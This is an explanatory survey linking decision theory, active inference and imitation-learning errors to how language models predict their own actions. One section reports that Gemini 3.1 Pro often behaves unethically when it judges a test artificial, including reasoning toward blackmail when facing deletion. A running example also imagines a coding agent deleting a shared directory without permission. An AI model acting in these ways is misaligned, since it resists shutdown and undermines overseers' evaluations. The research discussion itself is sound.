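In her main example, a volunteer lets neuroscientists implant a chip in his brain that controls his thoughts. They tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them. This belief alone won't make him walk. For him to walk intentionally, the chip must also make him decide to walk, and he will decide because something counts in favour of walking, not because of the evidence that he will walk.

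This doesn't mean he must forget the prediction while he decides. In a second version, a woman who keeps skipping her morning walk pays the scientists to make sure that at 7:30 she decides to go. At 7:15 it is cold outside, and she decides to stay on the couch, though she is still confident that the scientists will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks she may as well go, and she never had to stop believing that she would.

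This counts against Levi's weaker thesis. An outcome can be certain and still depend on a decision, because the decision may be certain too. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. That outcome is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide. Deliberation is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it. An agent that is sure it will ask before deleting can still have the choice.

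David Velleman argues in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that an intention is a belief that one will do something, adopted out of a desire for it to be true, and that the belief helps make itself true. In his view, people want to understand what they are doing, so expecting to do something gives them a motive to do it. They need no prior evidence for the belief, because forming it supplies the evidence.

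The chip example shows that an agent can be certain of its future act without yet intending it, so anyone who treats decisions as beliefs has to say which beliefs count as decisions. The example doesn't refute Velleman, since the volunteer's belief rests on what the neuroscientists told him. An agent can also intend to do something without being sure that it will. In Michael Bratman's example, a man means to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that once he is on his bicycle, he may absent-mindedly ride past.

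### Beliefs as maps

Demski formalizes the idea in *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, and credits much of it to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. His first example is magic that works only for people who believe in it. An agent that starts with an ordinary probability that the magic will work is stuck with that probability. Demski therefore starts the agent with a map f, the agent's own model of its response function, which takes each set of probabilities the agent might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct. An ordinary belief, which has no effect on what it is about, is a map that gives the same output for every input.

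The agent then settles on actual probabilities p under two constraints:

- **Epistemic constraint:** p must be a fixed point, so that f(p) = p.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among the fixed points, p must have the highest expected utility.

For the agent whose forecasts of rereading its instructions have fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the chances of deleting the directory at those points are 90%, 55% and 20%. If the agent wants to avoid deletion, it adopts the belief that it will certainly reread, and so it rereads. The epistemic constraint prevents wishful thinking because the agent can adopt only beliefs that will be accurate.

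Demski requires f to be continuous, so that a fixed point always exists. If the true response jumps, as the contrary agent's does, the agent's map must have a steep slope in place of the jump. Demski treats this as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge.

So far, the agent would have to choose twice, once to settle its probabilities and again to act on them. To avoid this, Demski wires the actuators, the parts that carry out actions, directly to the agent's forecasts. A robot's motor might turn on with the same probability that the robot assigns to that happening, or whenever that probability is high enough. Once the robot has settled its beliefs, it has nothing left to decide. It doesn't need a list of possible actions either, because an action is any part of the world that responds to its probabilities. For example, a general acts through troops who go where he expects, and a writer acts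 through fingers that type what she expects.

### Why the agent may not learn what it controls

Demski says that this account fails when the agent has to learn. If a programmer must tell the robot which motors respond to its beliefs, the programmer has in effect given it a list of actions. The robot should learn this for itself, but it observes only whether the event happened, not how likely its forecast made the event.

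Suppose the agent's map is a weighted average of several hypotheses, each a map of its own. The agent can give more weight to a hypothesis that pulled the forecast in the right direction. For example, if the forecast was one half and the event did not happen, a hypothesis that pulled the forecast down gains weight. This procedure gives no feedback on a hypothesis that agrees with the current forecast.

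Demski's example is a hypothesis that rules out a good fixed point. Suppose the true map for rereading is 3r² − 2r³, and a rival hypothesis is that the true probability is always half the forecast, r/2. If the rival has more than a fifth of the total weight, their weighted average has only one fixed point, 0. The agent therefore forecasts that it won't reread its instructions, and it doesn't. Both hypotheses predicted this perfectly, so neither loses weight. The rival is badly wrong about what would follow a forecast of 1, but the agent never makes that forecast. Demski compares this to the void bets on untaken actions, which also keep an agent from finding out that they are wrong.

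Demski is more hopeful about attracting fixed points. If the agent's forecast of rereading has reached 0.9, it rereads 97% of the time, so hypotheses that push the forecast up gain weight on average and the forecast moves towards 1. At 0.55 the agent rereads 57% of the time, so hypotheses that pull the forecast back towards 0.5 lose weight. An agent can seemingly learn fixed points that attract nearby forecasts but not those that repel them. This helps little if the attracting fixed points are much worse than the repelling ones. Demski offers these as reasons for pessimism, not as a proof that no version of FixDT could learn.

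### The bank-run example and active inference

Demski illustrates the problem with a news network whose forecasts of bank runs affect how many occur. The network wants as few runs as possible. It reports as accurately as it can and, when several forecasts would be accurate, chooses the one with the fewest runs. But each week, about 5% more runs occur than it forecasts. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, so the reporters raise the next forecast to 105, and about 110 follow. A forecast of no runs would be accurate, but it is a repelling fixed point, so every correction takes the network further from it.

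The remedy comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism tries to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses, either by changing its prediction or by acting on the world. In this theory, the organism's wants are predictions that it holds on to instead of changing. For example, a body that predicts a temperature of 37°C shivers when it gets cold instead of lowering its prediction. FixDT already derives actions from beliefs about those actions, and active inference biases those beliefs towards success.

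The network's executives therefore tell reporters to publish 10% less than their honest forecast. After a week with 100 runs, the reporters publish a forecast of 90, and about 95 runs follow. They then publish 85, and about 89 follow. Because of the bias, the number of runs falls slowly instead of rising slowly.

Demski objects that the network no longer reports its probabilities honestly, so it loses the accuracy that was the reason for using probabilities. Demski adds that viewers may notice the bias and correct for it. If they read 90 as 100, they react as they did before, and 105 runs follow.

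The bias could instead be built into the actuators. If a motor copies the robot's forecast exactly, every forecast is a fixed point, but none is an attractor, so the robot can't learn to use the motor. If the motor first shifts the forecast slightly towards the better outcome, only the best action remains a fixed point, and it is an attractor. But the motor then needs information about which outcome is better. Demski says the motor might as well take the best action given the robot's beliefs, which is ordinary decision theory again.

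### Language models as self-predictors

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 forum post written in the MATS research training programme with Richard Ngo as mentor, applies similar ideas to language models. The post argues that a language model has no utility function and only predicts. On this view, the model works out which world best fits the text so far and writes what would come next in that world. When developers connect its output to tools, its predictions start to change what it reads next. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* suggests, in an argument it labels speculative, that models' beliefs will do more to make the world match them as this feedback becomes faster and richer.

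The main evidence in the 2026 post concerns Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the model often recognises a test as artificial and still behaves unethically, in about a quarter of the cases where it thinks someone is evaluating it. It is more likely to do so when it thinks the scenario is a puzzle or a simulation than when it suspects a trap. In one scenario, an AI facing deletion has material it could use for blackmail, and Gemini reasoned that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario." The post argues that an agent with stable preferences would want the same outcome in every setting, whereas a predictor does what fits the scenario it is given.

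This evidence doesn't separate the two views as well as the post suggests. An agent that cared only about real harm would also behave differently in a simulation, where it thinks nobody gets hurt. Its preferences would be the same in both settings, and only its beliefs about the consequences would differ.

The post defines actions and goals as kinds of belief:

- An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor believes it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because whenever I believe that I will grab it, I do.
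- A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" is not, because it doesn't depend on what I do, and "I will freeze" is not, because I think it unlikely.

The definition of an action has to be read causally, so that it counts only beliefs that help bring about what they predict. Rain is more probable on days when an accurate weather forecaster expects it, but only in the evidential sense, because her belief doesn't cause the rain.

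### Telling an action from its consequences

Even on the causal reading, the definition is too broad, as the post acknowledges. If I believe that I will be hydrated, I drink and become hydrated. The belief makes itself true, but it is about a consequence of my action, not the action itself.

The post's solution is to look for the beliefs closest to the actuator. It treats as actions the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that, once known, leaves the predictor's other beliefs with no further information about what the actuator will do. For example, if we already know whether the coding agent believes it will run the delete command, learning that it also expects the directory to disappear doesn't help us predict whether the command will run. The set therefore includes the belief about the command but not the belief about the directory.

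This works if the agent sometimes holds one belief without the other, for example because it sometimes expects a colleague to delete the directory. If the agent always holds both beliefs or neither, we can learn as much about the actuator from one as from the other. Both also make themselves true, so we can't use the definition to tell which is the action.

The solution also assumes that we already know what the actuator is. For a language model connected to a shell, the actuator could be the program that draws the next token, in which case the actions are beliefs about single tokens, or the shell that runs the finished command, in which case they are beliefs about commands. FixDT was meant to let an agent discover what responds to its beliefs, but this definition starts with a predictor that has already learned this.

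The solution also does not help with goals. An agent that deletes the directory to free up space may also expect the deletion to appear in a log file. The log entry is probable and depends on the agent's action, so it is a goal under the post's definition, even if the agent is indifferent to it. Because the definition counts every expected side effect as a goal, a developer could not use it to identify what the agent is trying to do.

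### Weakness of will

People sometimes believe they will do something, think they should, and still don't do it. *On decision-prediction fixed points* argues that this is a failure of self-prediction and shouldn't happen to anyone who can predict themselves well enough. Readers objected that a person can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else.

Hieronymi uses a familiar character, Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but knows he will put it off. She thinks that being predictable does not make weakness of will more puzzling. When the professor reflects, he believes the reasons for writing are stronger. When the time comes, he may act on other reasons, or temporarily change his mind about which are stronger.

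The professor is a hard case for theories that build decisions out of beliefs. Suppose that if he forecasts with probability p that he will write the review, he writes it with probability 0.1 + 0.3p. The only fixed point is 1/7, or about 14%, so an agent that follows FixDT has to settle there. If the professor could convince himself that he was certain to write it, he would do so 40% of the time, almost three times as often, but his forecast would be wrong.

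Under active inference, he should hold the confident belief, since it raises his chances. But he also has to decide whether to accept the review. If he relies on his confident belief, he accepts, and 60% of the time he lets the editor down. Hieronymi thinks the reviewer should decline the invitation instead of trying to overcome the prediction by resolve. He needs an honest forecast to see that he should decline.

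The definitions in the 2026 post give an odd result for the professor. Not writing the review counts as his goal and writing it does not, because he thinks he probably won't write it and the outcome depends on what he does. The post acknowledges that its definition of a goal excludes ambitions that seem improbable at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. It suggests treating these as biases, which are beliefs held so firmly that other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjust to fit them. The professor's belief that he will write the review is not that firm, so he has only a weak bias towards writing it. This account omits his judgement that he ought to write it.

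An accurate forecast of weakness can also become an excuse. White's *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends some uses of self-prediction in deciding what to do but argues for a limit on them. In an example of White's that Hieronymi discusses, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he reveals it now, while it will make him popular. White objects that Pierre is using his own disloyalty to gain something that a loyal friend would have to give up. In another version, Pierre reveals the secret now because he would otherwise let it slip when it would do more harm. White accepts this reason because Pierre is trying to protect the friend he expects to betray.

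If the coding agent expects to delete the directory without permission at some point, it might do so at once to finish the task sooner, and the forecast would have helped cause the deletion. Or it might ask the developer to remove its ability to delete files.

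## When a model should count its own action as evidence

An agent sometimes misleads itself by treating its own action as evidence about the world. Suppose the coding agent learned its job from recordings of engineers who deleted a shared directory only after checking that it had a backup. They checked in a window that the recordings left out, and no deletion in the recordings loses data. When the agent sends the delete command, it hasn't checked anything, so the command is not evidence of a backup. But a predictor trained on the recordings will treat the command as proof that a backup exists.

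### Copying an expert who knows more

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion and explain it with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns to predict the expert from records that show which box the expert opened and what came out, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

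The model predicts the expert's choice as well as anyone could without knowing which box holds the prize. It gives each box a 50% chance of being chosen, and once the expert opens box 1, the model is certain the expert will find the prize. Suppose the model instead chooses a box itself, by drawing at random from its prediction. Whichever box it draws, it is again certain of finding the prize, but half the time it finds the frog.

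Let θ be the location of the prize and a the box opened. The model is using evidential evaluation, which weights the two locations by P(θ | a). This is correct for the expert's choice, because the prize's location influenced that choice. The location did not influence the model's draw, so the model should use causal evaluation, which keeps the even odds P(θ) and makes a prize 50% likely. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose that a model treat everything it generates as an intervention, do(a), and everything from outside as ordinary evidence, so that it learns from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

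The error can grow when the model chooses repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues describe a bandit problem with five arms, in which the best arm wins 75% of the time and the others win 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls arm 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best arm, so the model should lower its probability that arm 3 is the best. But the model also treats the pull as if the expert had made it, and the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. Together, the two updates double the odds of arm 3 relative to each of the other arms. The model's probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should have fallen to about 8%.

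Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it got stuck on a bad arm in two of the three runs, pulling that arm 19 times in one of them. It chose the best arm for eight or nine of the last ten pulls in every run when it treated its pulls as interventions. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains why the model gets stuck.

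Language models may make the same mistake with text. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that can't identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues accordingly. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be small when the rest of the context already reveals what a knowledgeable writer would know, and large when the context is ambiguous.

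A model can learn to make the correction through a method Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action and then acts. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the model for having given that action a low probability, whatever the model did. This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and can respond to situations the model has created. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording of the expert opening box 2 doesn't help, because it comes from a game with the prize in a different place. Ortega and colleagues leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

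### Expecting to play like an average player

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, predictor-policy incoherence, which is about the agent's own future moves rather than a hidden fact about the world. A model trained on many players learns that a player's moves are evidence of how good the player is. When the model plays, it chooses each move as if a typical player from the data would make the later ones. So it tends to avoid openings that work only if good moves follow.

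An invented game shows how this happens. A player opens with A or B. After B, luck decides the game, and the player wins 30% of the time. After A, the player chooses one of ten replies, of which one wins and nine lose. Experts make up 1% of players, and they always open with A and choose the winning reply. The other 99% open with A half the time and then reply at random, so they win 10% of those games. In 10,000 games, the results are:

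| Players | Games opened with A | Wins after A | Games opened with B | Wins after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 4,950 | 495 | 4,950 | 1,485 |
| All | 5,050 | 595 | 4,950 | 1,485 |

A model trained on these games estimates that A wins about 12% of the time (595 in 5,050) and B wins 30%. An agent that picked the opening with the higher estimate would always open with B. Developers can also turn such a model into an agent by conditioning it on success, which means having it predict what players did in games they won. Of the 2,080 wins, 595 began with A, so this agent opens with A about 29% of the time.

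Yet the agent never loses after opening with A. Every winning game in the data that began with A continued with the winning reply, so a model conditioned on winning always chooses that reply. The agent wins 50% of its games overall, but it could win all of them by always opening with A. The 12% figure is accurate for the players in the data but badly wrong for this agent, and a larger model or more games of the same kind would only estimate that figure more precisely.

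The example would also work without the experts. A quarter of the wins would then begin with A, and the agent would still win every game it opened with A. Douglas and colleagues use a card game in which every player in the data chooses at random. A player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. A model conditioned on winning starts with a diamond only a third of the time, although it would always win after doing so.

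The 12% resembles a spurious counterfactual because it underestimates a good action and makes the agent less likely to take it. But the agent that proves it should take the five dollars makes its proof true by not taking the ten, whereas the 12% comes from other people's games and would be the same whatever the agent did. How long the estimate stays uncorrected does depend on how the agent chooses. If the agent always picks the opening with the higher estimate, it never opens with A, so its own games can't correct the 12%, and the estimate becomes a real spurious counterfactual. If it opens with A 29% of the time, its games produce evidence against the estimate.

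### Retraining on the agent's own games

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on the agent's own successful games removes the incoherence in the limit. Each round changes the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation s as follows:

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · P(win | s, a)

The winning chance here is the chance under the agent's current policy, so it now reflects the agent's own later moves. In the invented game, A always wins and B wins 30% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of opening with A by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The share of games that the agent opens with A rises quickly:

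29% → 57% → 82% → 94% → 98%

Its winning rate rises from 50% to 70%, 87%, 96% and 99%. The theorem covers finite games that end in a win or a loss and assumes that the original policy gives every action some probability in every situation. The agent that always opens with B doesn't meet this condition.

The proof uses a measure of incoherence that adds up, over all situations, how much conditioning on a win changes the agent's choices. The measure is zero when the agent already plays as it would if conditioned on winning.

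To test this, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, conditioned it on winning and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They counted a win as 1 and a draw as one half. After two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second, even though it was fine-tuned only on games in which it moved first. A rough measure of incoherence did not fall steadily. For the first player, it was 4.5 before fine-tuning and 4.6 afterwards. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but the experiment doesn't show that lower incoherence caused the better play.

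Retraining also reduces self-delusion. In a second experiment, a model learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by watching experts who knew the code. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the other five varied. The experts never set a switch wrongly, so the model expected the lock to open once it had set the last five switches, even though it was guessing. Douglas and colleagues then fine-tuned it on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures. The gap between its expected and actual chances of success, measured as a divergence between probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had to guess the positions that varied.

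Ortega and colleagues warn that the opposite can happen if a model's text ends up on the web and developers train on it, because this only confirms the model's delusions. The two results are compatible because the padlock attempts included the lock's response, whereas a web page that wrongly names Maxwell as an author may contain nothing that shows the mistake. Retraining corrects the model only if the new data record the effects of its actions.

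Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason reinforcement learning turns language models into more capable assistants. They tested the idea only on small models and simple games. They also suggest that developers could leave some of these errors uncorrected to stop a model from carrying out dangerous plans that need many good moves in a row.

### Agents that resemble one another

Treating an action as an intervention prevents self-delusion, but it also discards information when other agents resemble the one acting. Two copies of a language model that receive the same request will probably respond similarly, so one copy's response is evidence about the other's, even if neither can affect the other. Meulemans and colleagues call such resemblances functional similarities. They can arise because agents share an origin, as copies of one base model do, or because separately built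 agents arrive at the same solution to a problem.

To take account of them, Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded Bayesian agent, which considers itself part of the world it predicts. Its hypotheses are complete universes. Each universe λ specifies how the agent itself behaves as well as how everything else responds. The agent gives each universe a weight w and updates the weights after its own actions as well as after its observations. After a history h and an action a, the new weight is

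w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in universe λ, and ρ is the average over all universes, weighted by w. The best version of this agent plans ahead with these updated weights and takes the action with the highest expected value. The factor λ(a | h) is what separates this agent from the one that Ortega and colleagues recommend, because treating an action as an intervention removes that factor.

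Keeping the factor makes a difference only if the agent thinks its own policy, π, is related to its environment, ν, which includes any other agents. Meulemans and colleagues measure this relation in each universe by

S(λ) = log [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

If S is zero in every universe, the embedded agent learns nothing about the environment by learning about the policy, so it behaves just like an ordinary Bayesian agent. They argue that S should not be zero everywhere, because a universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. An agent that considers simpler hypotheses more probable should therefore give more weight to the universe with identical agents.

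### When the agent's predictions are accurate

The agent's estimates are useful only if they are defined and accurate. The grain of uncertainty, which requires every possible history and action to have some probability, makes them defined. The condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of truth makes them accurate for what actually happens. If υ is the true universe, there must be a constant C greater than zero such that, for every history h,

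ρ(h) ≥ C · υ(h)

An agent meets this condition if it gives the true universe any positive weight at the start. Its predictions then converge to the truth, and its expected total prediction loss stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the starting weight is one in a thousand, that limit is about 10 bits.

This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. If the agent starts with different beliefs, it may act differently, which changes the universe those beliefs must include. The problem is worse when two agents model each other. If one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change, and the other agent's hypotheses may no longer include it. Meulemans and colleagues construct sets of universes that avoid this regress, but their agents need an oracle that no computer could implement.

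The model that opens boxes does not meet the condition. It learned only from the expert, so it gives zero probability to opening a box and finding the frog, which happens half the time when it chooses for itself. If it had learned from its own choices, it would have found that each box holds the prize half the time, whichever one it picks. P(θ | a) would then equal P(θ), and conditioning on its action would give the same answer as intervening. Treating actions as interventions is therefore a fix for models that describe someone else's choices, and an agent whose model accurately describes its own choices doesn't need it.

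### The one-round Prisoner's Dilemma

Meulemans and colleagues call a set of policies and beliefs a subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions for each agent:

- The agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, when it counts its own actions as evidence.
- What the agent expects to happen matches what does happen.

Their main example is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose each agent believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε. Given that one agent defects, the probability that the other also defects is ε/ε = 1, however small ε is. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so both agents cooperate. As ε shrinks to zero,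 their expectation that both will cooperate becomes exactly right.

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium because defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1 if the other player's choice stays the same.

The cooperative result depends on what the agents believe would happen if they defected, which neither does. Suppose an agent assigns probability ε to the outcome where it alone defects, instead of the outcome where both defect. As ε shrinks to zero, the agent still becomes certain that both will cooperate, but it now expects a payoff of 3 from defecting, so it should defect. As long as both agents cooperate, they can't learn from their results which belief about defecting is correct.

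In another example, two agents come to believe that they are alike by playing repeatedly. The agents are identical, but they don't know it, and each cares only about the current round. Let c be the probability an agent gives to the other being a copy, and let q be the chance that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. Then

value of cooperating = 2c + 2(1 − c)q

value of defecting = 1 + 2(1 − c)q

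Cooperating is better when c, the probability an agent assigns to its opponent being a copy of itself, is above one half. Suppose two agents both start with c at 10%. They defect at first, but their moves always match, which is evidence that they are copies. Their c rises above one half once the chance that an unrelated opponent would have defected in every round so far falls below one in nine, and both agents then begin to cooperate. If the agents start out believing that too many unrelated opponents always defect, c never passes one half and they defect forever.

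Meulemans and colleagues also show that an ordinary Bayesian agent can cooperate if it thinks its opponent may be a device that copies its moves. The agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the opponent's. An observer who sees only the moves can't tell this agent apart from one that correctly treats its choice as evidence about a copy.

### Beliefs about actions that nobody takes

Meulemans and colleagues prove that in infinitely repeated games where players see each other's moves, embedded agents that meet both conditions get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. But this equilibrium may not be a good one. When agents must also learn their rewards from the environment, any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent that always takes the five dollars could be in equilibrium if it believed that taking the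 ten would be disastrous.

They call such a belief dogmatic. Like other low estimates of untried actions, it persists because the agent never tests it. An ordinary Bayesian agent can have the same problem if it is wrong about what an action would cause. An embedded agent can also believe that merely departing from its usual policy would be evidence that it is in a bad universe. The agent that believed it would run a command only if its instructions were corrupt was reasoning this way.

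Curiosity may not be enough to correct this, because an agent won't investigate an action that it expects to be catastrophic. Thompson sampling is a stronger form of exploration. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. Some agents that explore this way eventually learn an optimal policy, but they may disable themselves in the process. They would still count as having learned an optimal policy, because every policy is optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

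Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter standard, the embedded equilibrium. It requires all agents to use the same distribution over the universes that are possible given how they are related (they may run the same program, for instance), so they can no longer believe whatever they like about untaken actions. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an embedded equilibrium if this distribution reflects that the players always choose the same action. In repeated games, agents that start with identical beliefs about the universe approach an embedded equilibrium. But someone has to supply the shared distribution, and if it misdescribes how the agents are related, their estimates for untaken actions will be wrong.

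### What carries over to foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues think embedded Bayesian agents are a useful idealisation of agents built on foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind current language models. A foundation model that controls an agent can predict the agent's actions and observations in one sequence, as an embedded agent does. Many deployed agents are also copies of the same model, so one agent's choice is evidence about what the others will choose.

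The paper doesn't claim that its theorems apply to foundation models. These models learn by gradient descent on batches of separate episodes, whereas an embedded agent updates explicit beliefs over one continuous life. It is an open question whether such training can approximate the predictions that the theory requires. A practical approximation would probably also lack a grain of truth, and the convergence proofs don't cover agents that choose by writing out a chain of thought. The theory also assumes that all agents consult the same oracle, so their predictions of one another are consistent by assumption.

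Pretraining adds a further difficulty because a language model first learns to predict text written by people who often knew things that the text doesn't show. This is the situation that produces self-delusion, so the model's predictions about its own actions may describe those people better than they describe the model.

### Testing whether an action is evidence

To find out whether an agent's action is sound evidence for some fact, a developer can check whether the two go together in the agent's own decisions. The developer lets the agent choose as it normally would in many similar situations and records how often the fact holds after each choice. The developer then forces the same actions on the agent, at random, and records the results again. There are three main cases:

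- If the fact goes with the action in both sets of trials, the action helps to cause it. This would happen if opening a box determined what was inside, and Ortega and colleagues note that the model would then be right to draw conclusions from its choice.
- If the fact goes with the action only when the agent chooses freely, something influences both. Two copies that share weights and instructions will match when they choose freely, but forcing one to defect won't make the other defect.
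- If the fact goes with the action in neither set, although the model predicts that it should, the model has learned the connection from somebody else's choices. The boxes are an example, since the model finds the prize half the time whichever box it opens.

The same records show predictor-policy incoherence. The model predicts a 12% chance of winning after opening with A, but the agent wins every game it opens that way.

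Dogmatic beliefs are hard to test because if the agent never takes an action, there are no free choices to count. In that case, the developer has to work out whether anything could influence both the choice and the fact. The prize's location can't influence a model that has no information about it. If the agent can already see the relevant information, such as a note in its context confirming the backup, its action provides no further evidence.

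Copies of a language model are a less certain case than they seem, because the software usually samples each copy's tokens separately, so the copies share a probability of cooperating but not the result of the draw. Suppose an agent knows that it and its copy each cooperate half the time, independently. Its own cooperation is then no evidence about the copy's, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it should expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Now suppose it thinks their shared probability of cooperating is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If it cooperates, the copy cooperates with probability 82%, and if it defects, with probability 18%. It should then expect 1.64 from cooperating and 1.36 from defecting. The agent's choice is evidence about the copy in the second case only because the agent is uncertain of their shared probability.

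If the coding agent runs the delete command without checking for a backup, its action is not evidence that a backup exists. But if a thousand copies of the agent have received the same instructions on a thousand servers, its action is evidence that many of the other copies are deleting directories too.

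## How well language models predict their own behaviour

The theories so far assume that an agent has some estimate of what it will do, and researchers can measure how accurate a language model's estimate is. A developer could ask the coding agent whether it would delete the shared directory without permission, then place it in that situation in many fresh sessions and count how often it deletes the directory. In such tests, models predict themselves only moderately well, and they often succeed because they know how AI systems in general behave. Researchers disagree about whether models also have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same behavioural data would lack.

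### The self-prediction test

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test that later researchers have built on or criticised. In one session, they ask a model what the second character of its response would be if it received a certain prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". In a separate session, they give it the prompt and check the forecast against its response. If the model writes "Fuji", the correct forecast was "u". Other questions are whether the model would answer with an even number, and whether it would pick the option that makes more money.

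The researchers ask for a property of the response because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the word "suppose" and simply complete the sentence. They also forbid written reasoning, so the model can't draft a response and then inspect it. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software draws each token, to zero so that it always takes the most probable token and each prompt has a single correct forecast. The baseline is the score from always giving the most common answer. If a model writes even numbers 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is right 80% of the time without using any information about the particular prompt.

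Testing in separate sessions keeps the forecast from influencing the act. Suppose the coding agent deletes the directory in 40% of sessions when nobody asks for a forecast. When the developer does ask, it forecasts 10%, and with that forecast in its context it deletes the directory 15% of the time. The forecast is wrong by 5 percentage points for the sessions in which it was made, but by 30 for sessions without a forecast. In separate sessions, the response function is flat because the agent acts without seeing the forecast, so only a forecast of 40% is accurate, and making that forecast doesn't affect the deletion rate. However, the test then measures what the model does without a forecast in its context, which may differ from what a deployed agent does after making one.

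Questionnaire experiments on 11 frontier models suggest that models' stated intentions can match their actions much better when both occur in the same conversation. Within one conversation, intentions about a specific behaviour matched actions about as well as people's do. In separate conversations, they still matched for implicit bias, which training shapes, but not for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which depends heavily on the prompt. The closer match within one conversation could come from the stated intention or from other context that the statement and the action shared.

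### Four sources of a correct forecast

Suppose the coding agent forecasts that it would ask first, and in fresh sessions it does. It could have reached this forecast in at least four ways:

- It simulated the answer. The network worked out what it would do on meeting the directory and reported the result.
- It recalled a learned fact about itself. For example, its training data may have stated that this model asks before deleting files.
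- It relied on general knowledge. If most AI assistants ask before deleting shared files, the same forecast would be right for almost any of them.
- It had access to its internal states. Part of the network represented something about the network's own processing, such as a leaning towards asking, and the forecast drew on that.

Simulation is easy to confuse with access to internal states because both use a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. A model that simulates an answer uses its activations to work out a response, as it would for any prompt. A model with access to its internal states, in the sense meant here, would also have activations that represent something about its other activations.

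Researchers can distinguish some of these sources by comparing forecasts. The table shows what we should expect if a model relied on only one source.

| Comparison | Simulation | Learned fact | General knowledge | Internal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model learns to forecast from the same record of behaviour | The model forecasts itself better | No difference, if the record reveals the fact | No difference | The model forecasts itself better |
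| Further training changes the behaviour without describing the change | Forecasts follow the change | Forecasts stay the same | Forecasts stay the same | Forecasts follow the change |
| Researchers check the forecasts against other models' behaviour | They fit the model itself best | They fit the model itself best | They fit all the models about equally | They fit the model itself best |
| Researchers check them against a nearly identical model's behaviour | They fit almost as well | They fit almost as well | They fit about equally | They fit the model itself better |

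### Self-prediction against prediction by another model

Binder and colleagues made the first two comparisons. They trained each model on 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own behaviour, paired with correct answers. Before this training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Afterwards, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of task not in the training data.

After training on the same record of Llama 70B's behaviour, Llama predicted that behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, did so 31.8% of the time. When both models were trained to predict GPT-4o, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. A difference in ability can't explain both results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't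 close the gap. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

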